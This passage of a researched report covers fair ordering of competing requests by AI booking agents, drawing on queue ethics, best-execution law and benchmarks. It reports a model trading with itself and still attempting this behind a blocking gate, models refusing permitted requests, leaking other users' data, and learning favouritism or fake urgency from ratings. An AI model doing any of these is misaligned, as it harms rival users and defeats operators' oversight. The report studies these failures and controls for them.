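|---|---|---|
| Queue | 68% | 7% |
| Lottery | 28% | 18% |
| Auction | 4% | 75% |

Many people in the survey separated fairness from willingness to pay, but the survey doesn't show why they preferred the queue. In 1986, queuing for tickets usually meant standing outside a stadium, where everyone could see who had made the effort. The same people might have answered differently if software had taken the places at the front of the queue.

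*Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* describes later discussions about intensive care during the pandemic, in which participants rejected a lottery as inappropriate when lives were at stake and at first preferred first come, first served. As they talked, they began to worry that people with better access to a hospital would get there sooner.

*Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols*, a review of many studies of public opinion, found weak support for breaking ties by arrival order or by chance. Some people preferred arrival order to chance, while others thought arrival order would deepen social inequality. In one consultation, participants suggested a coin toss, but only as a last resort.

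Ethicists often view lotteries more favourably than queues. According to *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, the bioethicist Govind Persad and colleagues count lotteries as fair but reject waiting lists because they favour well-off people and are open to corruption. *Systemising triage* similarly calls arrival time at a hospital "a rather imperfect randomiser", since it depends on things like distance and mobility.

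Discussion groups can reveal people's reasons and how those reasons change, but they can't measure how common a view is. Findings about intensive care also apply poorly to restaurant tables, and none of this research covered agents that compete in fractions of a second. The research does suggest that an operator should explain a lottery before using one, because many people don't see it as fair at first.

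### How long a window should be

If speed shouldn't earn priority, an operator has to choose a time window within which requests count as simultaneous. If users can't predict when a window begins and ends, the chance that a short lead puts one request in an earlier window is the lead divided by the window's length. The table shows the window lengths that keep this chance to about one in ten.

| Source of the lead | Example of a lead | Window needed |
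|---|---|---|
| A trading firm's equipment | 10 millionths of a second | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Distance and connection speed | 0.4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| A faster subscription | 6 seconds | 1 minute |

Exchanges could therefore remove the advantage of speed with a delay that no human investor would notice. Budish (2016) suggested windows of 100 or 10 milliseconds, which are long for a computer. With a 10-millisecond window, a lead of 0.01 milliseconds would matter one time in a thousand.

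Requests to AI agents need longer windows, but not always as long as the table implies. An operator that ranks requests by arrival time has already removed the head start that a faster subscription gives. It can also start a half-second window when the first request arrives and treat all competing requests within it as equal, so a lead of 0.4 seconds never matters. Someone who asks just after the window closes still misses out.

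Waiting is riskier the faster strangers take the remaining places. When Barmann tried to book a San Francisco restaurant, a month of tables went in about 90 seconds. At a steady rate, about 4 per cent of them would have gone in four seconds and two thirds in a minute. An agent could wait a minute, or even an hour, with little risk before booking a routine clinic appointment that usually stays open all day. An hour's wait would also give people who don't keep an agent on watch a chance to ask for the appointment.

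Often the operator needn't wait. If tables go on sale at noon, most users will have told the agent what they want beforehand. The operator can treat all the requests it holds at 11:59 as one batch, draw lots to set their order and start booking at noon. The same method works when several users are watching for a cancellation. At the hotel, averaging the bills afterwards also avoids a wait.

The remaining case is sudden requests for something that the agent can't divide and that strangers may soon take. Collecting these requests for half a second to a few seconds before acting on any of them cancels most differences in connection speed, with little downside. This helps only among the operator's own users, who as a group still have to race everyone else. Only the clinic or restaurant can end that race, by collecting all the requests itself before it gives anything out.

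## Does the duty to get each user the best result settle the order?

An operator might hope to avoid ranking Ana, Ben and Chloe by promising each of them the best result it can get. Brokers already owe their clients a similar duty, called *best execution*, to seek the best result reasonably available for each order. The law doesn't extend this duty to agents that book rooms and appointments, but the duty shows what such a promise would commit an operator to.

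### Article 27 in Europe

Article 27 of MiFID II requires investment firms to take "all sufficient steps" to get the best possible result for clients when executing their orders. Firms must consider price, costs, speed, the likelihood that the trade will go through and settle, the order's size and nature, and anything else relevant. For a retail client, the firm must judge the result by the total of the price and the costs of the trade, so a low price with high fees may not be the best result. If the client gives a specific instruction, such as naming a market, the firm must follow it.

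Each firm must also have a written policy for carrying out orders. Clients must consent to it in advance, and the firm must show on request that it followed the policy. Firms may not accept payment for sending orders to a particular market if that would breach the rules on conflicts of interest. A similar rule for AI agents would limit the commissions an operator could take from booking sites.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explained the standard in a published answer, *Best Execution* (2016). "Sufficient" steps are a higher bar than the "reasonable" steps an earlier law required, but a firm needn't get the best possible result every time. It has to check continually that its arrangements work well and correct any faults.

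ESMA's *Technical Standards specifying the criteria for establishing and assessing the effectiveness* (2025) reports that some firms could not properly show that they had followed their own policies. New standards in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2026) require firms to set limits in advance on how far their prices may stray from market data, and to review their policies at least once a year. A client's instruction will bind the firm only for the part of the order that the instruction covers. The standards came into force on 12 August 2026 but apply only from 12 February 2028, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation on firms order execution policies* (2026).

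### Rule 5310 in the United States

American brokers follow FINRA's *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning*, last amended in 2014. A firm must use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market for a security, so that the customer's price is "as favorable as possible under prevailing market conditions". Whether a firm has been diligent depends on factors such as the kind of market, the size and type of the trade, how many markets the firm checked and how accessible the quoted prices were.

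A firm that doesn't check each order must review its results regularly and rigorously, at least once a quarter, and compare them with what other markets could have offered. FINRA's *Customer Order Handling*, part of its 2026 oversight report, lists never making that comparison as a common failing among firms. A firm can't transfer the duty to anyone else.

The SEC proposed its own best execution rule in December 2022 but withdrew it in June 2025. *Regulation Best Execution* (2025) states that the SEC doesn't intend to issue a final version and would have to issue a new proposal if it decided to pursue the rule again. FINRA's rule therefore remains the main detailed standard for share trading, although the SEC also reads the general ban on fraud as requiring best execution.

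### Why the duty can't rank clients

Both rules consider one client's order at a time. At the hotel, the best result for each of Ana, Ben and Chloe is the 100-dollar room. They can't all get that result, because they would pay 300 dollars in total and the three rooms cost 370, no matter who is served first. The duty gives each of them an equally good argument for going first.

The American phrase "prevailing market conditions" avoids the contradiction but doesn't settle the order, because the agent can do its duty under all six orders. Once Ana has the first room, the best price available to Ben is 120 dollars, and the agent does its duty by getting him that room. If Ben goes first, the agent does its duty to Ana by getting her the best price still available.

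Jezek and Satchell (2010) make this point about fund managers in *Asset Management with Price Impact and Fair Treatment of Clients*. A manager can get each client the best result that conditions allow when that client's turn comes and still decide who gains, because the manager's earlier trades helped create those conditions.

The duty does rule out missing a better deal. If a hotel next door has an equally good room for 110 dollars, the agent should find it. The three users would then pay 330 dollars in total, but the agent would still have to decide who pays 100, who pays 110 and who pays 120.

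Specific instructions don't settle the order either. Ana can tell the agent which hotel to book or how long to wait. But an instruction to serve her before Ben also concerns his request, and he can give the opposite instruction.

FINRA requires firms to make every effort to execute marketable orders, those that can trade immediately at current prices, "fully and promptly", which is the closest it comes to saying whose order goes first. If requests arrive one at a time, acting promptly on each has the same result as time priority. But if the agent already holds all three requests when tables go on sale, it can't be equally prompt with all of them.

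The required reviews may also miss a user who always comes last. FINRA's reviews are organized by security and type of order, and the new European checks by class of financial instrument. Suppose an operator aims to get two thirds of its bookings within 20 dollars of the cheapest room, and always serves Ana first, Ben second and Chloe last. It can meet that target every time even if Chloe's room always costs over 20 dollars more than the cheapest. The operator would notice this only by comparing results user by user.

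### When one client's order raises another's cost

Fund managers face the same conflict when several clients want to buy the same stock. Suppose each share a manager buys raises the price of the next by two cents. Buying *q* shares then costs about 0.01*q*² dollars more than it would at the starting price. Client A wants 10 shares and client B wants 30. If each traded alone, A would pay about $1 extra and B about $9. If they buy all 40 shares together, the extra cost is about $16.

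The additional 6 dollars arise because each client makes the other's shares more expensive. Economists call this an external effect, and Satchell and Scherer, in *Fairness in Trading*, argue that it raises a question of fairness for any manager with several clients. The manager can divide the cost in several ways:

| | A pays | B pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trades with the other absent | 1 | 9 | 10 |
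| A goes first | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| B goes first | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Pro rata | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| In proportion to cost alone | 1.60 | 14.40 | 16 |

No division can give both clients the result they would have had alone, because they would have paid 1 and 9 dollars separately and the total is now 16. Pro rata sharing splits the additional 6 dollars equally, though it can look unfair to A, who pays four times what A would have paid alone while B pays only a third more. It also charges each client what they would pay on average if the manager tossed a coin for who went first. The division in the last row instead raises both bills by 60 per cent. The duty of best execution doesn't determine whether to compare the increases in dollars or in percentages.

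Trading last can hurt a small client much more than a large one. In a numerical example by Jezek and Satchell, one client has 10 million to invest and another has 100 million, and the price rises at an increasing rate as the manager buys. Trading last instead of first raises the small client's average price by about 3.3 per cent and the large client's by about 0.3 per cent.

The researchers expect managers to choose whichever order earns them more in fees, since clients can hardly observe it. They suggest a rule that all clients who trade together get the same price. The manager could give clients different prices only if a minimum time passed between one client's trades and the next client's.

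### Planning for several accounts

Iancu and Trichakis (2014) write in *Fairness and Efficiency in Multiportfolio Optimization* that managers usually plan each client's trades separately, carry them out together and split the cost pro rata. Separate planning underestimates the cost. A's plan would allow for 1 dollar, but the bill would be 4 dollars, and A might have bought fewer shares if the manager had taken B into account.

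AI traders could repeat this mistake. In *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models divide large share orders into smaller ones and time them. On data from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, the better of two models beat the best conventional method by 0.65 basis points, or 6.5 cents per $1,000 traded. This is good evidence that a model can seek a better price for one client. But the system plans each order separately, and the simulation fills it at recorded prices, so one client's simulated purchases never raise another's costs.

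O'Cinneide, Scherer and Xu (2006) proposed planning all the accounts together to maximise the clients' total benefit after trading costs. They considered this fair because the clients would end up with the same trades if they competed in an open market. Iancu and Trichakis object that a client can do worse than if its account were planned separately, even though the manager used that client's information to help the others. The method also tends to favour large accounts, whose trades cost the most. If A and B won't change the size of their orders, the total cost is 16 dollars however the manager divides it, so maximising total benefit doesn't determine how much each pays.

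Savelsbergh and colleagues (2010) instead looked for a set of trades in which no client would want to change its own trades, given what the others were doing. That prevents one kind of complaint, but another set of trades might leave every client better off.

Iancu and Trichakis combine joint planning with protection for each client. A client must pay at least what its trade would have cost alone, and at most the amount it adds to the total. In the example, A would pay between 1 and 7 dollars and B between 9 and 15. Each client must also do at least as well overall as it would under the usual practice of separate plans and pro rata costs. The baseline for this last condition is the pro rata result, not what the client would have paid if nobody else had traded. If A and B can't change their orders, the only division that meets it is 4 dollars for A and 12 for B.

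The method is more useful when a client is flexible. In the researchers' example, one client must invest one unit of money in share X, while another can split one unit between X and an equally attractive share Y. Trading *x* units of X costs *x*², and trading *y* units of Y costs 3*y*².

| | First client pays | Second client pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate plans, pro rata | 1.75 | 1.50 | 3.25 |
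| Joint plan, pro rata | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Joint plan, saving shared equally | 1.625 | 1.375 | 3.00 |

When planning alone, the second client puts 0.75 units into X. The joint plan lowers this to 0.5 because the manager knows that the first client is also buying X. Under pro rata sharing, the first client gets the whole saving, although only the second client changed its trades. Iancu and Trichakis would let the manager divide the saving between the two clients.

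The same thing can happen with hotels. If Ben moves to a 120-dollar room elsewhere that he likes just as much, Chloe's price falls from 150 dollars to 120, but Ben gains nothing. The agent could charge him 105 dollars and her 135, so that each saves 15.

Even with this method, Iancu and Trichakis leave open whether the manager should maximise the total gain or favour the client who does worst. Managers may also struggle to measure how much each client values a result. A later model, *Multiportfolio Optimization*, instead uses each client's target return. An agent could similarly ask users what price they hope to pay, though they might exaggerate if the answer affected their bills.

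### The best result without a public price

A broker can compare a client's price with market data, but nobody keeps a public minute-by-minute record of what people pay for hotel rooms. Securities law offers a partial solution, because securities that seldom trade may also lack recent prices. FINRA requires firms to have written procedures for these securities, which may include looking at earlier trades and asking other firms for quotes.

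The European Commission requires firms that fill a client's order by trading directly with the client to check their price against the current market price. If there is no reliable market price, they use the price of something similar, and they use an internal model only if that is unavailable too. An AI operator could check a room's price against the hotel's current prices, then against prices for similar rooms nearby, and use its own estimate only as a last resort.

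This check doesn't replace the ban on going ahead of users. When the operator bought the first room and offered it to Chloe for 185 dollars, the hotel's only remaining room cost 190. The offer would pass a comparison with the current price, but only because the operator's own purchase had left only the most expensive room. The operator should therefore save the prices from before its first booking.

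A clinic appointment may have no price. The best one could be the earliest, the nearest or the one with a particular doctor, so the agent needs to know what the user cares about before it books. Otherwise, an operator could describe almost any appointment as the best result.

The operator could keep a promise to get each user the best option left when their turn comes. Users could hold the operator to that promise, but they would need a separate ordering rule to know when their turn was.

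### Slowing one user to help another

Neither Article 27 nor Rule 5310 has an exception for delaying one client's order to help another. If the agent held back Ana's request so that Ben could have the 100-dollar room, it would fail her by this standard, even if Ben needed the money more. If Ana told the agent that she was in no hurry, it could then serve Ben first without ignoring her wishes.

A delay can also benefit the person who waits. Suppose the share price in the earlier example recovers overnight. If A waits until tomorrow, A's cost falls from 4 dollars to 1 and B's from 12 to 9. A gains as long as the day's wait does A less than 3 dollars' worth of harm. If the harm is between 3 and 6 dollars, both can still gain, but B must give A part of B's saving, and the manager should get their agreement first. If the price recovers more slowly, they gain less from waiting.

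The trading costs would be the same if B waited instead. The manager's duty to each client doesn't determine which of them should wait, so the client who loses less by waiting could volunteer, or they could draw lots.

A short pause for everyone is easier to justify than delaying Ana because Ben is waiting. How short it should be depends on the market. FINRA advises firms to update their internal limits to match current standards of promptness. Half a second is slow for a share trade but hardly noticeable for a hotel booking. The operator should tell users about the pause before they ask for anything.

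## Can AI models be trained to keep to an ordering rule?

An operator that writes an ordering rule still needs the agent to follow it. The operator could train the model on the rule, explain the rule in the model's instructions, or have ordinary software set the order. Existing tests of AI models are relevant to each option, but none covers exactly this problem.

### Obedience to rank

The closest large test is Muses-Bench, in which Yang and colleagues tested 26 models in simulated offices. Each simulated user has an authority level, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive.

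In one task, several people send instructions at once, some of which conflict. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to work on a new product while an engineer asks to continue it. The model lists the instructions it accepts and those it refuses, following the higher-ranked person when two conflict, and then carries out the ones it accepted. The researchers score the list from 0 to 100, deducting points if the model accepts an instruction it should refuse or refuses one it should accept. They score the work separately by checking simple requirements such as a word limit.

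In another task, the model guards confidential material such as salary data. It has to help authorised people and turn away the rest, some of whom pretend to have permission. In the remaining task, it arranges a meeting by asking people when they are free.

| | Selecting instructions | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Helping authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
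| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 95.9 | 57.9 | 64.4 |

The best models nearly always pick the right instructions, but newer releases don't always do better. GPT-5.4 scored 20 points below the older GPT-5.1.

Models also carry out instructions less well when users conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 94.2 to 86.8 and GLM-5.3's from 94.2 to 91.2. Conflict may explain only part of these drops. GPT-5.2 scored about 88 when instructions agreed and 77.3 when they conflicted, but still only 77.7 when Yang and colleagues gave it each top-ranked request by itself. For that model, the instructions in the conflict cases were probably harder. Qwen3-30B improved from 60.2 to 71.2 in the same test, so competing requests do seem to distract some models. The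 researchers didn't run this test on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Explaining the policy more fully had mixed effects. When the prompt included a register of everyone's authority and a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B gained 7.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 5.8, while the changes for two other models were small enough to be chance. When an outside gate passed on only the requests of the highest-ranked users, GPT-4o mini gained 15.3 points and Qwen3-30B lost 5.2. That loss could be chance, or the gate may have removed context the model needed. The gate was given the right answers, which a real one would have to work out.

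Some models have prior assumptions about who matters. In one variant, the prompt often gave the top authority to an intern or a junior employee, with an explanation that authority followed responsibility for the task. Three of the four models tested scored as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points.

All this concerns rank rather than timing, because every request in the instruction task reaches the model in the same turn. Ana, Ben and Chloe have no ranks, so a model could score 100 on this task and still always give the clinic's last appointment to whoever comes first in its list.

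### Who goes first among equals

There appears to be no published test of whom a model serves first when two of its users want the same item and neither outranks the other. This may be partly because developers still build most assistants around one person. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when such assistants involve other people, and notes that memory, permissions and actions often remain organised around a single user.

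The closest test is *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which models control a simulated household robot that lives with several people for a week at a time. The 750 scored episodes include one set about situations that affect several residents. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.5 per cent of all episodes but 77 per cent of that set, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 82 and 71 per cent. All seven leading commercial models tested did worst on that set. When residents' wishes conflict, the robot has to negotiate, for example by offering terms that each person can refuse. The scores measure how well it handles the conflict, but not whom it tends to favour.

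One of their checks is encouraging for ordering rules. They took 11 episodes about a Korean family's New Year customs and reversed the customs, so that the robot had to serve children before elders, for instance. Models passed under the reversed custom in 56 of the 57 cases where they had passed under the original, following the order they were given even against tradition. But this was a small sample of cases the models could already handle, and the household rules stated the custom outright.

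### Leaving it to the model's sense of fairness

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, give operators reasons for caution about replacing the rule with an instruction to be fair. They asked models the same questions that 150 people had already answered. Each person or model played one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure, and had to decide whether their share was acceptable or whether to swap it for someone else's.

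The models gave the same answer as the matching person between 55 and 67 per cent of the time, and more advanced models did no better than small ones. The models were also stricter than people. In one comparison, where each pirate saw only their own share, people accepted 80 per cent of shares and GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 33 per cent. A substantial fraction of people made swaps that left them worse off but helped someone else, while most models never did.

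The wording of the question also changed the standard that models applied. The researchers examined the reasoning of three models. These models tended to compare their share with an equal split, or with the other shares, when asked whether their share was acceptable, but mostly considered their own gain when asked whether they wanted to swap. An agent told to "be fair" could likewise apply one standard when it plans a booking and another when a user complains.

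These pirates judged their own shares, whereas an agent divides things between other people. Also, none of the pirates had a greater need than the rest. Han and colleagues also found that changing the model's setting or assigned personality seldom shifted its judgments much. That consistency would help a model apply a written rule, but the operator still wouldn't know which rule the model would apply without one.

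### An ordering rule in plain clauses

The following example rule combines parts of the views on who should go first. An operator could reasonably choose different numbers.

1. The operator's own requests go after every rival request from a user.
2. The agent uses what a user tells it only for that user.
3. Rival requests that arrive within two seconds of the first count as simultaneous. So do all the requests the agent already holds when something becomes available. Later requests wait.
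4. If the agent can't serve all the simultaneous requests, urgent needs go first. The agent asks every rival the same published question and checks the answers where it can.
5. If users can share the result, they do. They pay the same price for similar rooms, or get equal quantities up to what each asked for.
6. If they can't share it, the agent draws lots. Each user has one ticket, plus one for every draw they have lost since they last won something of the same kind.
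7. The agent records the rival requests and the clause it is applying before it books anything, and the result afterwards.

At the hotel, Ana and Ben ask within two seconds of each other, so they pay 110 dollars each. Chloe asks later and pays 150, and the operator pays 190. At the clinic, Ana and Ben draw lots for the appointment.

Physicists have a rule with a similar purpose for dividing work at large experiments. *Proposing, never assigning* (2026) describes how to allocate shifts among institutions, each of which owes a certain number of points. The institution that has filled the smallest fraction of its quota chooses next, regardless of when it submitted its preferences. For example, one that has filled 5 of its 20 points goes before one that has filled 8 of 10. If other criteria leave a tie, a published random seed breaks it, so anyone can repeat the draw and get the same result.

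In *Designing for Disagreement*, Ng (2026) considers whom a public robot should help first when two people need it. In Ng's design, the station running the robot would approve a few rules in advance, such as urgent needs first or order of arrival, and only its staff could switch between them. If the robot made a tourist wait while it helped someone who had lost a wallet, it would tell the tourist which rule applied and how to object. Ng has not tested the design, but an AI agent could easily give users the same explanation.

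Developers can train a model on a clause if they can write a test case, know the right answer and score what the model did. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) turns the duty of loyalty into checks of this kind, such as whether a seller's payment influenced a recommendation without the user being told. Most of the clauses above are at least as precise as that one. The hard parts are recognising which requests conflict and which needs are urgent, so a training set needs many borderline examples of both.

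### Swapping names, times and wealth

A swap test changes one detail of a case and compares the results. Suppose Ana asks for the clinic's last appointment at 9:00:00 and Ben asks at 9:00:01. Neither has an urgent need or extra tickets. The table shows how some changes should affect Ben's chance under the illustrative rule.

| Change to the case | Ben's chance of the appointment |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
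| Ana and Ben exchange names | 1/2 |
| Ben asks at 9:00:01.9 | 1/2 |
| Ben has an expensive address and a premium subscription | 1/2 |
| Ben writes more insistently | 1/2 |
| Ben asks at 9:00:03 | 0 |
| Ben lost the last draw for an appointment | 2/3 |
| Only Ben needs the appointment before a flight tonight | 1 |
| The operator makes the other request instead of Ana | 1 |
| The clinic has two appointments | 1 |

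Both kinds of row matter because a model that decided every case by coin toss would pass all the rows where Ben's chance should stay the same and fail only those where it should change.

Test designers also have to separate arrival time from position in the prompt. The requests usually appear as a list, earliest first, so a model that favours Ana could be responding to her arrival time or to her place in the list, much as the shopping agents in Magentic Marketplace usually took the first offer. Designers can tell which by listing Ben first without changing the times. Clues to wealth need similar care, because an address may also suggest how far someone lives from the clinic, which could affect what they need.

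If the ordering rule uses a lottery, the model should call a random number generator instead of choosing a name itself. A tester can then check in a single case whether the model entered the right people with the right number of tickets. If the model picks the winner itself, a tester needs about 800 trials to reliably detect a bias of 55 to 45.

The swap tests should measure effort as well as results. A tester can count how many clinics the agent checks for each user, how long it keeps trying, and whether it suggests an alternative to the user who loses out. The tester should also try different rules. A model that follows "earliest first" but fails when the rule is "latest first" has probably learned a habit of favoring the earliest request instead of learning to apply the rule it is given.

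### What training has achieved so far

No known experiment has trained a model to follow this kind of ordering rule, so the evidence comes from related skills. Kim and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, on social situations, and the share of robot episodes it passed rose from 26.8 to 52.9 per cent. The gain was smallest in the set that involved several people, from 20 to 36 per cent. Most of the overall improvement came from carrying out decisions properly, such as speaking to a resident instead of only writing a reply.

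Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, studied whether agents stay loyal to someone outside the conversation. Each agent represents one person while talking to another. For example, it might represent the seller of a used car while a buyer tries to learn the lowest price the seller would accept. An agent can fail by revealing confidential information, giving way under pressure, or refusing to do what the person it represents wants. Of 13 models, nine failed in less than a fifth of the cases. Three failed in more than half, almost always because they refused too much.

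A prompt with seven rules cut the failure rate of one model, Qwen3-32B, from 25 to 12 per cent. But it raised the average failure rate of the three models that refused too much from about 60 to 75 per cent. The rules also caused agents to mistake their own principal for the other party. In 12 cases designed to provoke this mistake, they wrongly refused nine times. Labelling each message with its speaker cut the wrong refusals to three. An agent that serves Ana and Ben would also need reliable speaker labels.

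Li and Shi then trained a smaller model to imitate the one with the rules, by matching the probabilities that model gave to each next word. Average failures fell from 47.8 to 39.2 out of 108 as scored by one AI judge, but only from 42.6 to 41.4 as scored by another. The smaller drop could be chance. The trained model also did about ten percentage points worse on new cases than on those used for training. Further rounds of training mostly replaced leaks with refusals, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, increased failures from 33 to 46.

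Greenwood found a similar problem with GPT-4o mini, an older model, after giving it a written contract that set out its duties. An AI judge passed the model in 33 of 40 consumer cases and all seven business cases. The model failed mainly by declining requests that the contract allowed. Only three of the 47 cases tested for conflicts of interest, and only one tested for duties owed to two parties, so the results are weak evidence of how the model treats rival users.

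Training on people's judgments is also risky. When Han and colleagues trained two small models on the pirate answers, one improved mostly by copying the most common answer, and the other became much worse at questions about swapping. A written rule avoids part of this problem because it specifies the right answer where people disagree.

These experiments used small models and modest amounts of data, and a leading developer could do far more. But the repeated excess of refusals suggests that a model trained to watch for people with competing interests may start to delay or refuse ordinary requests. Its training should therefore include many cases in which it should simply do what is asked, such as when two users ask for train times.

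### A scheduler instead of a disposition

The operator could leave the order to a scheduler, a separate program that receives every booking request and applies the rule. Flattery and urgent wording don't affect a scheduler, and it applies the rule the same way no matter how many requests it has handled. It can also draw the lots and keep each user's tickets.

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,680 simulated trading sessions in which Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 bought shares or offered to buy and sell them. The only breach its monitoring detected was an account trading with itself. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions with no controls and in 2 of 30 with a one-sentence reminder of proper conduct. A gate that checked every order before it reached the market cut the number to zero.

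The gate also reduced Sonnet's legitimate two-sided trading by about 15 per cent. Most of the 89 orders it rejected broke a limit on how many prices Sonnet could quote at once, and only 16 would have traded with Sonnet's own orders. The reminder did not detectably reduce Sonnet's trading, but Haiku traded less after the reminder and gained no detectable benefit. Operators should therefore test each control on the model they use.

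Nandi and colleagues stress that an absence of alerts doesn't prove that a model is complying. With the gate on, Sonnet still tried to trade with itself, and the gate stopped it. A scheduler could similarly hide a model's continued attempts to book for the operator first. The operator should record blocked attempts and also test the model in a simulation without the scheduler.

A scheduler can apply the rule only when it detects that requests conflict. Suppose Ana asks for a table at a particular Italian restaurant, and Ben asks for "somewhere nice near the station" on the same night. If the agent decides that the same restaurant suits Ben best, their requests conflict, but a program that compares the wording would miss the conflict. Nandi and colleagues give a trading example of the same weakness, in which a gate that checks orders separately may reject a single order for 60 units but accept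 six orders for 10 units each.

Much of the agent's work also happens before any request reaches the scheduler. The model might check ten restaurants for Ana and two for Ben, or tell Ben that nothing is available on Friday when something is. Ben would then get worse service even if the scheduler applied a fair rule to the requests it received.

The ban on using one user's information for another needs both kinds of protection. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents could see several users' preferences, each labelled by owner. They were told to put the current user's preferences first, but they still sometimes applied another user's, such as a taste for business-class flights. Models can also become worse at keeping secrets as a conversation goes on. In Muses-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's score for keeping secrets fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

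Ordinary software can prevent many of these leaks. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments with simulated users in which an agent retrieved other people's entries from a shared memory. Keeping separate memories, filtering entries by owner, and checking an entry's owner before the agent uses it could each block the leak. But a component that checks for competing requests needs information from everyone's requests, so the operator should pass it only the facts it needs, such as the restaurant, date and time.

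It makes sense to use both a scheduler and training. The scheduler would set the final order, and training would focus on noticing conflicts, describing requests accurately and making an equal effort for everyone, which the scheduler can't do.

### How satisfaction scores could teach favouritism

Developers commonly train models on people's preferences between answers. A separate reward model learns to predict those preferences and scores each answer with a single number, and the main model learns to produce answers that score highly. Yang and colleagues point out that this training merges different users' wishes into one objective. Li and Shi think it also teaches models to defer to whoever is speaking. They regard this deference as the underlying cause of the disloyalty they measured, but they did not test that directly.

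A rating usually comes from one conversation, which is a problem when users are rivals. If Ana's copy of the agent gets an appointment that Ben also wanted, she rates it highly, and Ben's disappointment doesn't lower that score. Her copy may learn to describe every request as urgent, because a scheduler would then put her first.

Adding up everyone's ratings doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Ana and Ben each give 5 points when they get the appointment. When they don't get it, Ana gives 1 and Ben, who is more patient, gives 4.

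| | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the appointment | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Ben gets the appointment | 1 | 5 | 6 |

A model trained to raise the total rating would learn to serve Ana, because she complains more when she loses. If Ben seldom leaves a rating, training rewards the model even less for helping him. The same can happen if an operator trains on renewals or revenue instead of ratings. Losing a premium subscriber costs more than losing a free user, so the model may learn to put the subscriber first, even though its rule doesn't say to.

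Developers can reduce this by scoring all the rivals' conversations together and rewarding the agent for applying the rule correctly, whoever wins. Users' ratings can still shape how clearly and politely it explains the result. Developers can also run pairs of cases that differ only in a name or subscription, and penalise differences in treatment that the rule doesn't call for. They would also need a minimum standard of service, since an agent could pass this comparison by serving both users equally badly. The agent could also avoid the rule by treating rivals as unrelated, so some training cases should contain conflicts that the developers know about but the agent has to find for itself.

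## Can an outsider check that the order was fair?

A user who loses an appointment to another of the agent's users can't tell whether the agent followed its rule. To check, the user would need to know which rule applied, who else asked and when the agent acted, and the operator holds that information.

Brokers' customers have the same problem. Rule 5320 lets a firm choose its written method for ranking pending orders, but paragraph (b) requires the firm to apply that method consistently. An inspector can then use the method to work out whose order should have gone first and check whether it did.

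That comparison depends on good records. When a firm buys shares in its own name to fill a customer's order and relies on the exception for such trades, FINRA requires records that let it reconstruct those orders "accurately, readily, and in a time-sequenced manner". This requirement covers only those trades, but anyone checking an AI agent would want the same kind of records.

### The Western Asset case

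Western Asset Management, a California bond manager, told clients that it allocated investments in a way it believed was "fair and equitable". The SEC's *Complaint* (2024) accuses the firm's former co-chief investment officer, Kenneth Leech, of cherry-picking from January 2021 to October 2023.

Leech traded mostly Treasury futures and options, through accounts that combined several clients' trades. The broker usually didn't know which client a trade was for. Leech began trading at about 5 a.m. He typically made a single phone call at about 1 p.m., after the exchange had set the day's settlement prices, to tell an assistant which clients would get the trades. By then he could see which trades had made money.

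On 4 November 2021, for example, he sold thirty-year Treasury futures at several prices. He assigned a sale at $161.50, with a gain of about $85,000, to the portfolios he allegedly favoured. He split a sale at $161.25 between both groups, and assigned a sale at $160.25, with a loss of about $357,000, to the other portfolios. Most of the favoured portfolios belonged to a strategy he had founded, in which each dollar could earn the firm about four times as much revenue.

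The SEC compared how much each trade had gained or lost by the end of its first day. The favoured portfolios had net gains of more than $600 million and were up in all 34 months, while the others had net losses of more than $600 million and were down every month. The SEC put the odds of this happening by chance at less than one in a trillion.

Such odds rule out luck but not other innocent explanations, such as portfolios that needed different trades. The SEC answered that Leech often gave both groups the same instruments on the same day. It also found no bias towards first-day gains in trades he couldn't steer, which one broker assigned to the favoured strategy by default. After the firm stopped him trading for the other portfolios in October 2023, the favoured ones roughly broke even on first-day results. An auditor of an AI agent could similarly compare bookings whose order the operator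 could influence with bookings whose order it couldn't.

Reports of Leech's plea differ because he changed it. Claims Journal reported on 8 June 2026 that he had pleaded not guilty (*Wamco to Pay $100 Million in SEC Settlement Over Leech Trades*). Four days later he pleaded guilty to one count of obstructing justice (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former Chief Investment Officer Pleads Guilty*). Prosecutors had accused him of lying to the SEC when he testified that he had "an allocation in mind" as he placed trades (Stempel, 2026, *Former star US bond manager Kenneth Leech pleads guilty*).

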